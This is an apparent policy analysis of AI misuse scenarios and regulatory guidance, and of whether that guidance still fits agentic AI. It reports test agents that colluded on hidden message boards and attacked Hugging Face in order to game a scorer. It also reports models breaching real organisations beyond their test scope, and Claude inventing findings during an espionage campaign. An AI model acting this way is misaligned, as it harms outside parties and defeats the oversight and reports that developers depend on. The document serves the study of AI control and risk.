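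A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, since a model with a constant 45% chance of success would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time and six or more about as often. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is the more likely explanation.

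This simulation would cover the part of the hospital attack that begins after an employee has opened the email. AISI gives the model a foothold in the network from the start, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. In a real hospital, an alarm might lead the staff to disconnect the infected computer at step five.

AISI concludes that the model can at least attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it has access, but that the test cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulation may be a fair proxy for an attack on a clinic where nobody monitors the network, but it tests only some of what an attacker would need against a large hospital with a security team. It also leaves out the ransom and any injury to patients, so it cannot be used to estimate harm.

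### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into the live networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

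Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported having login details that did not work.

The table compares the campaign with the hospital scenario and AISI's simulation.

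| | Hospital scenario | AISI's simulation | 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group | Testers who give the model a goal | A well-resourced, state-sponsored group |
| Autonomy | The model helps with one or more steps | The model does every step after initial access | The model does most steps, and people approve the main decisions |
| Target | A working hospital | A small network without defenders | About 30 real organisations |
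| Harm | Injured patients, a ransom and repairs | None | Stolen information |

Published scenarios had already included states as attackers. But Murray and colleagues had estimated with their cyber risk model that AI would reduce the risk from espionage by states, partly because it might mislead skilled attackers. Claude made things up, which gives that reasoning some support. Still, a skilled group found Claude worth using on a large scale, which is some evidence against the idea that such groups gain little from AI.

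The model's level of autonomy matches the published scenarios less closely. In many of them, a person carries out the attack and a model helps with particular tasks. In this case, the model carried out most of the attack, but people still made the most important decisions. A lawyer could argue that a person who approves each break-in provides meaningful human oversight, which would put the attack outside California's cyber definition even if the model did 90% of the work.

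The known harm was also far below the level in most official scenarios. The report describes no deaths or shutdowns, and it doesn't estimate the monetary value of the stolen information. A rule that counts only casualties and property damage might give this campaign almost no weight, although a government whose secrets were taken abroad would consider the theft serious.

Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and it could see only what happened on its own service. It suggests that attackers probably use other advanced models in similar ways, which is plausible but goes beyond its data. Anthropic later reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals.

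In an analysis of accounts it had banned, Anthropic argues that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk cyber attackers, and that how well they organise AI systems to do the work matters more. If that is right, the usual practice of sorting attackers by skill needs revision. A scenario writer could respond by giving a criminal group poor hacking skills but a good system for running AI agents, a combination that might have seemed inconsistent a few years ago.

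### Persuasion without an election

In the manipulation scenario described earlier, a group uses private conversations to persuade its opponents' voters that their polling station has moved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on one part of that scenario. The researchers first released the study in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up.

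In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated to politics.

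The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching on how the AI had argued, the debaters were still about 4 points behind. The difference disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it wrote about 300 words per message and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. With the restriction, it made about 12 claims. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce.

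Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. This is the most relevant finding for an attempt to mislead voters. It may not fully apply to false claims about where to vote, because a polling station's address is easier to check than a policy argument.

In a final experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give some of a real £1 bonus to a children's charity. Talking with a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

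The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

Whether this is reassuring depends on the scenario. A campaign to change a country's beliefs would have to repeat its conversations or accept a small lasting effect, but a lie about a polling station only has to be believed until the polls close.

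The study tests the step at which a model persuades someone who is already in the conversation. The participants were paid volunteers, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The experiments did not test whether the group could find the right voters, get messages to them and persuade them to reply. With invented numbers, suppose the group contacts 100,000 voters, 2% have a full conversation and 5% of those stay at home as a result. The scheme would cost

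100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100

votes. If the AI were twice as persuasive, the figure would be 200, but so it would if twice as many people replied. A safeguard that stops mass messages could therefore do as much good as one that makes the model less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that, for mass persuasion, the number of people an actor reaches can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

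### Common harms that scenario sets neglect

Misuse reports cover a different range of harms from the official lists of catastrophes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes extortion, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The September 2026 report covers seven areas, including scams and fraud, surveillance, influence operations and conventional weapons, as well as cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its cases include a network of fake dating apps, and systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

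The scenarios in most laws and guidelines rarely cover fraud or surveillance. Neither is among the EU Code's four specified risks, though a company may have to consider surveillance as a risk to privacy and other fundamental rights. Meta has a scenario for large-scale scams, but many other thresholds exclude fraud because each victim loses a modest amount. If a million people each lost $2,000 to scammers who used AI, they would lose $2 billion in total, but California's law might not count these losses because they did not come from a single incident.

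Drafters have a reasonable defence, since they wrote these rules to prevent disasters and the police and banks already deal with fraud. A company that spread its attention over every common crime might have less left for a rare attack that could kill thousands. But this defence holds only if readers treat the list as a list of possible disasters. If a company presents the same list as its assessment of "AI misuse", the list will not be representative of the harms its users suffer.

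Surveillance is a harder case because the actor may be a government. A state that uses AI to track critics can severely harm many people without an explosion, an epidemic or a ransom demand. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI included a story about this, so the idea was already available when later lists left it out.

Unlike the familiar novice scenario, the biological cases in the September 2026 report involved scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. They therefore look more like NIST's individual with advanced expertise than its lone amateur. The newspaper wrote that the researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, while an Associated Press report carried by WDBO referred more cautiously to research that could have led to such weapons. The difference matters because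 scientists also study dangerous agents to treat people, and a developer may find it hard to establish what a researcher intended.

### Why misuse records are a biased sample

The number of cases in these reports doesn't show how often each type of misuse occurs. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An ordinary scam is unlikely to appear in such a report, even if it has many victims.

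A larger dataset reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the analysis, reports that the most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was for offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught through its automated safeguards and investigations, and someone who asks a model to write malware is probably easier to catch than someone who asks for a polite email to a hospital's accounts department.

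Uneven detection can make a rarer kind of misuse look more common. In an invented example, 1,000 fraudsters and 100 hackers misuse a model, and the developer catches 5% of the fraudsters and 60% of the hackers. Its records will contain 50 fraudsters and 60 hackers. A reader would conclude that hacking was slightly more common, although fraud was ten times as common.

The bias can also reinforce itself. A developer that worries about cyberattacks builds better tools to detect them, finds more of them and then has more evidence that they deserve attention. If it has no scenario for a type of fraud, it may never look for the signs. Records of misuse may therefore seem to confirm a developer's scenarios partly because it looked for the misuse it was already worried about.

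A lack of recorded cases is just as hard to interpret. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on their outputs. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred cheaper models, or some misuse may have escaped notice. The report also can't cover people who run open models on their own computers, where no company sees what they type.

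Even a well-documented case of misuse rarely establishes uplift. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, wider or deeper an attack went because of AI, but it cannot observe the same criminals attempting the same attack without AI. A laboratory trial is stronger in that respect because it has a comparison group, although its participants are not criminals.

Records from outside AI companies, such as a bank's fraud claims or a hospital's incident log, could correct some of these errors because they don't depend on whether an AI company noticed anything. Their weakness is that the victim usually knows what was lost but not whether the attacker used a model.

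## Whether the guidance still fits more capable systems

Many scenarios in the guidance begin with a person who wants to do harm and asks a model for help. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being told to. NIST's drafts on misuse, the EU Code, the state laws in California and New York, and the frameworks of Meta and OpenAI all predate this attack. Whether they still fit depends on their assumptions about models and users.

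### Five assumptions behind misuse scenarios

| Assumption | How the guidance relies on it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A human intends the harm | NIST's threat profiles name an actor with a motive and resources | An agent causes harm that nobody asked for |
| The model assists | Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person with a task | Agents plan and carry out the whole attack |
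| Proxy models predict the next one | Developers forecast abilities from existing models | An ability improves suddenly, or many agents together can do what one cannot |
| Human skill limits scale | Estimates multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each can make | Agents work in large numbers and share what they learn |
| Testing is safer than release | Developers test a model, often with its filters off, before deciding who may use it | A test harms outsiders |

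These were reasonable assumptions for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, since it cannot attack anyone unless a person acts on its answer. NIST also qualified some of them. It warned that forecasts are uncertain, and its cyber appendix considers attackers who use agents. But that scenario still involves an attacker whom a company can try to identify and block.

The assumptions also depend on each other. If every attack needs a person to direct it, the number of skilled people limits the number of attacks, and a model that no outsider can use is fairly safe. Neither conclusion holds once a model can act as the attacker.

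### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The benchmark's developers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible because their flaws could not be exploited. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who put the number of impossible tasks at roughly 200.

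Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

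Most of the agents' joint work was an attempt to cheat. They could already produce the expected answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer from the company's data. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how the agents obtained their answers.

Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. In their recorded reasoning, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but that they wanted to help their "peers". Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were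 attacking Hugging Face.

No human intended this harm, so the first assumption fails. A check on the user's identity would have found only OpenAI. The second assumption also fails, because the agents planned the work as well as carrying it out. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents that had little chance of passing their own tasks to risk those tasks in experiments for the group.

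Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. This is a problem for anyone who uses tests of one agent to predict what a large number will do. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of finding some way around a restriction. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

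1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

but among 1,200 agents it is

1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

If the agents can share the discovery, all of them can use it once one succeeds. A developer that ran ten attempts would probably not see a success.

Proxy models can also mislead a developer about a single agent. In AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview got only six steps further on average than the next best model, yet it was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Small gains in the success rate at each step compound over a long task. If an agent has a 93% chance of success at each step, it completes all 32 about 10% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so about 38% of the time.

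The July attack also shows a gap in NIST's approach to estimating cyber harm, which starts with the number of attackers. In July that number was zero, and the risk depended instead on how many agents OpenAI ran, how likely each was to leave its task, and how many other agents would follow.

The evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the company disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that the investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

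The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Cotra has since written that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents' willingness to attack an outsider for so little gain partly supports this view. But they were seeking a better test score rather than lasting control, and the report cannot show how they would behave with more at stake.

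### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a configuration error involving Irregular, the outside company that also tested Astra.

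In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, in some runs because it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise.

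Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' values, because it had given the models false information. This fairly describes how each incident began, but it explains less convincingly why Opus 4.7 continued, since another model in a similar position stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did a million runs would expect about 43 to reach outsiders. This figure is only illustrative, since four of the six runs involved the same company and an error in a test's setup is likely to affect many runs. Still, it shows why rare mistakes matter when a developer runs so many tests. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed the problem.

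Both companies' incidents contradict the assumption that testing is safer than release, and careful testing contributed to them. Under NIST's guidance and the EU Code, testers should draw out everything a model can do, which often means switching off its filters. The Citizen's *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards in its public models, which the test environments lacked, would have blocked this behaviour.

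This is a better reason to treat the test itself as a hazard than to test less, because a developer who tested less would release models without knowing what they could do. Before the run starts, the developer should have evidence that the environment can contain the model, as a laboratory would before handling a dangerous virus.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The title uses the term "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The practices therefore apply to agents that companies already have.

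According to a summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures for limiting the task's scope or ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

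The earlier draft, NIST AI 800-1, covers how a model might help someone who wants to cause harm. The October document covers how an operator would contain an agent, notice that it had left its task and stop it. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's network locks the staff out of the patient records. A developer following NIST AI 800-1 would look for the criminal behind this, but under the October document it is a control incident because there is no criminal.

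The document's own examples go beyond hacking. They include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties without permission, exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, and making unauthorised payments. These scenarios are as incomplete as the three examples in the 2023 executive order because each describes an action without the steps before or after it.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition well. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because Anthropic had told the models to attack something. The example about human error suggests that a faulty setup does not excuse the agent. Opus 4.7's decision to continue looks like a departure from its task. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear if it mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

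The definition excludes prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in, for example, an email. This helps investigators separate the agent's own behaviour from an attacker's, and the two need different repairs. But the hospital's patients would be in the same danger either way, and the cause may not be known in the first hours. An operator that waited to learn the cause before using its plan for control incidents would lose the time when the plan is most useful.

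Several of the practices reverse the old assumptions. Operators should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, keep logs where agents cannot alter them, and stop similar agents when one misbehaves. They should also have people check key facts and compare one model's analysis with that of a model from a different family. This would have reduced the METR investigators' dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol.

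The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's description of the intended audience, which singles out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". The agencies thus accept that testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use. But they leave the most important decision to the company, which may start or resume a run once senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. An outsider would find that judgement as hard to challenge as a developer's "risk tolerance" under the earlier draft.

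NIST also plans to cover misuse and uninstructed action together. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the agency may add a second part to its main incident response guidance to address misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind this plan. NIST has set no deadlines for the work.

### The organisations on the receiving end

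An executive at a security company argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's October document is written for the wrong readers. He counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the document is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

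His company sells services to potential victims, so he has an interest in this argument. He also says little about how the document would help them. Under its practices, developers should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party was not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with that party's staff. An affected company would benefit if the developer did this.

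The criticism is stronger on timing. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the first victim would have had six days to save its evidence, and the second might have had none left. Three days after discovering its July incidents, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, but the earliest incident could have occurred more than three months before that, in April.

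That last delay shows that a duty to notify depends on the developer noticing first. A scenario written from the victim's side would start with a hospital administrator who sees strange activity and doesn't know that it comes from an AI agent at a company the hospital has never dealt with. It would raise questions that the agencies' list barely covers, such as whom the administrator should call and how the person who takes the call would identify the right developer.

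### Whether the risk had been foreseen

The 2023 executive order and the EU Code had both warned that models could escape human control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency plans a year before the attack. In 2026, the United States and several allies issued advice on AI agents that listed "behavioral misalignment" as a concern, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

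The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies risks from very capable AI, pointed out to NIST in its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) that the draft covered only misuse by malicious actors. It asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It added that these dangers overlap with misuse, since a malicious person might use a powerful model carelessly and lose control of it.

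In a May 2026 report, METR had also collected 44 actual incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done.

The problem was therefore foreseeable when the guidance was written. But after naming a risk, someone still has to describe how the harm could happen, build a defence and check that it works. NIST's drafts on misuse only named the risk. The Code also required scenarios, but the Commission could not enforce it until a few weeks after the attack.

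OpenAI's safeguards were to keep the agents apart and give them no internet access or way to communicate. These safeguards failed, and OpenAI had not fixed the problems sufficiently after earlier signs of trouble. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and a model had gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June.

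A general warning about loss of control would not necessarily have led an engineer to check whether agents in separate tests can exchange messages, or to find out what an agent does when its task is impossible. Even a written scenario about an AI takeover might have omitted both details, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

OpenAI has since promised stricter limits on internet access, better isolation, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and faster escalation of alarms. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, developers also need to change how agents behave when they run into an obstacle.

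The warnings may still have done some good. People at METR and the AI companies were already looking for this kind of behaviour, which probably made the July incidents easier to recognise and investigate, though no one can know what would have happened without the warnings. But nearly three years after the order named the evasion of human control, hundreds of a leading developer's agents could attack another company without the developer knowing.

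### Broad rules and specific scenarios

If drafters keep missing scenarios, they could rely less on scenarios and more on broad rules. One such rule might require any agent able to find and exploit unknown software flaws to run where it cannot reach outside systems, whoever gives it instructions. This would have covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents without requiring drafters to imagine a group of agents worried about a scorer or a real company with a fictional company's name. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold similarly describes what a model can do without specifying an attacker.

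MIRI suggested an even broader rule, under which a developer might promise not to deploy a model if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that deployment would kill more than 1,000 people. MIRI acknowledged that nobody has good methods for telling whether a model exceeds such a threshold, and it wanted independent reviewers to assess a full safety case for the most severe risks. As worded, the promise applies only to deployment, so it would not cover an evaluation.

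A more basic difficulty with the isolation rule is that OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they were already following it. OpenAI had not enabled internet access, and Anthropic told its models that they had none. Another rule telling them to isolate their agents would have added little unless someone had tested the isolation.

Assessing capability alone also misses an important part of the risk. Anthropic's three models could all break into real systems, but one stopped when it understood what it was doing. A rule based only on capability would not distinguish between them. Developers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and they can learn its tendencies only by putting it in particular situations.

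Specific scenarios provide those situations. Suppose the hospital's network agent has to restore a broken scheduling system by six in the morning and cannot, but finds that a supplier has a working copy on its own servers. Without estimating how often this would happen, a tester can see whether the agent reports the failure, asks for help or breaks in, and can then change the deadline or add a second agent that suggests the break-in.

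Developers risk preparing only for the scenarios they know. Under one of the October practices, operators check their repaired controls by replaying the incident that exposed the weakness. This is a good minimum, but a company that does nothing else will have tested its controls only against the July 2026 incident. It could make the impossible tasks in ExploitGym solvable, pass the replay, and still have agents that behave badly when they run out of time or money.

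The legal duty should therefore be set out in broad rules, with specific scenarios used to check compliance. The duty should apply whether an AI system is acting on instructions from a criminal, a customer or nobody. The scenarios should change regularly, and independent testers should write some that the developer has not seen, much as inspectors test nuclear plants with mock assaults. Combining the two approaches would cost more than using either alone. The rules would also need exceptions, because a hospital's agent that can never reach an outside system cannot download a security update.

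### Forecasts and updates under the EU Code

Measure 1.1 of the EU Code is one of two provisions meant to keep company frameworks from falling behind their models. It requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

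A stated forecast is better than an unstated one because it can be shown to be wrong. Suppose a company defines five tiers that it has not yet reached and gives each a 20% chance of being reached within a year. If the forecasts were sound and the tiers independent, the chance of reaching three or more would be about 6%. A company that did reach three would therefore have some reason to think its forecasts were too slow. This evidence is weaker than the 6% figure suggests, because a model that improves at one task often improves at others, so the tiers may not be independent.

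Measure 1.1 does not require signatories to score the accuracy of their old forecasts. MIRI had asked NIST to recommend keeping a record of capability predictions and their accuracy, and NIST's January 2025 draft suggests a similar record for proxy models. The Code would be stronger if it required such a record.

The forecasts also estimate only when a model will reach a level that the company has already defined, so more accurate forecasts would not help if that definition describes the wrong thing. For example, a signatory could predict correctly that its model would reach a cyber tier in July and still not foresee that 1,200 copies of it would work together.

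Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. Examples include a material change in how the company develops models, a change in a model's capabilities or tendencies, and serious incidents or near misses involving the company's own models or similar ones. The reassessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

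The Code's inclusion of similar models is valuable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found incidents going back to April. Whether or not the Code prompted that search, it shows why a company should check its own records after a rival's accident.

The measure probably would not have prevented the July attack. The message boards in May and the administrator access in June look like near misses, but a near miss triggers a review only if someone notices it and takes it seriously. The signatory also decides whether its grounds are "reasonable". Every major developer had METR's 44 cases to consider in May, but a company could have argued that none of them showed that its own risks were unacceptable.

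A year is also a long time between compulsory reviews, since AISI's results on its simulated network changed noticeably between April and May 2026. A shorter fixed period would help, although frequent reviews could become a formality. It may be more useful to require a review before a company greatly increases how many agents it runs together, how long they run or how much access they have, since each of these changes can create new risks without a new model.

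### Which parts carry over

| Part of the guidance | Verdict | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios as a chain of steps | Carries over | The steps show where to place a safeguard, whether a person or an agent takes them |
| NIST's starting point, a human actor | Needs revision | Profiles should allow an AI agent, or a group of agents, as the actor |
| Marginal risk | Carries over for misuse, needs revision for uninstructed action | If no person planned an attack, the model may account for all of the harm |
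| Uplift studies | Carry over for misuse | They do not measure what agents do without a person |
| Estimates based on the number of attackers | Need revision | They should add the number of runs, the chance that an agent leaves its task, and how many others follow |
| Forecasts from proxy models | Need revision | Developers should test groups of agents and keep a record of past errors |
| Identity checks and filters on users' requests | Carry over for misuse, fail for uninstructed action | There may be no malicious user to identify |
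| Protection of model weights | Carries over | It should also cover attempts by the model itself to copy them |
| The assumption that testing is safer than release | Fails | Developers should show that a test environment can contain the model before they use it |
| The Code's duty to assess loss of control | Carries over | It needs scenarios about ordinary tasks as well as extreme ones |
| The Code's forecasts and updates | Need revision | Signatories should score old forecasts and review their frameworks before large changes in how they use agents |
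| The October definition of a control incident | Carries over, with gaps | Response plans should also cover prompt injection and organisations that did not know an agent could reach them |
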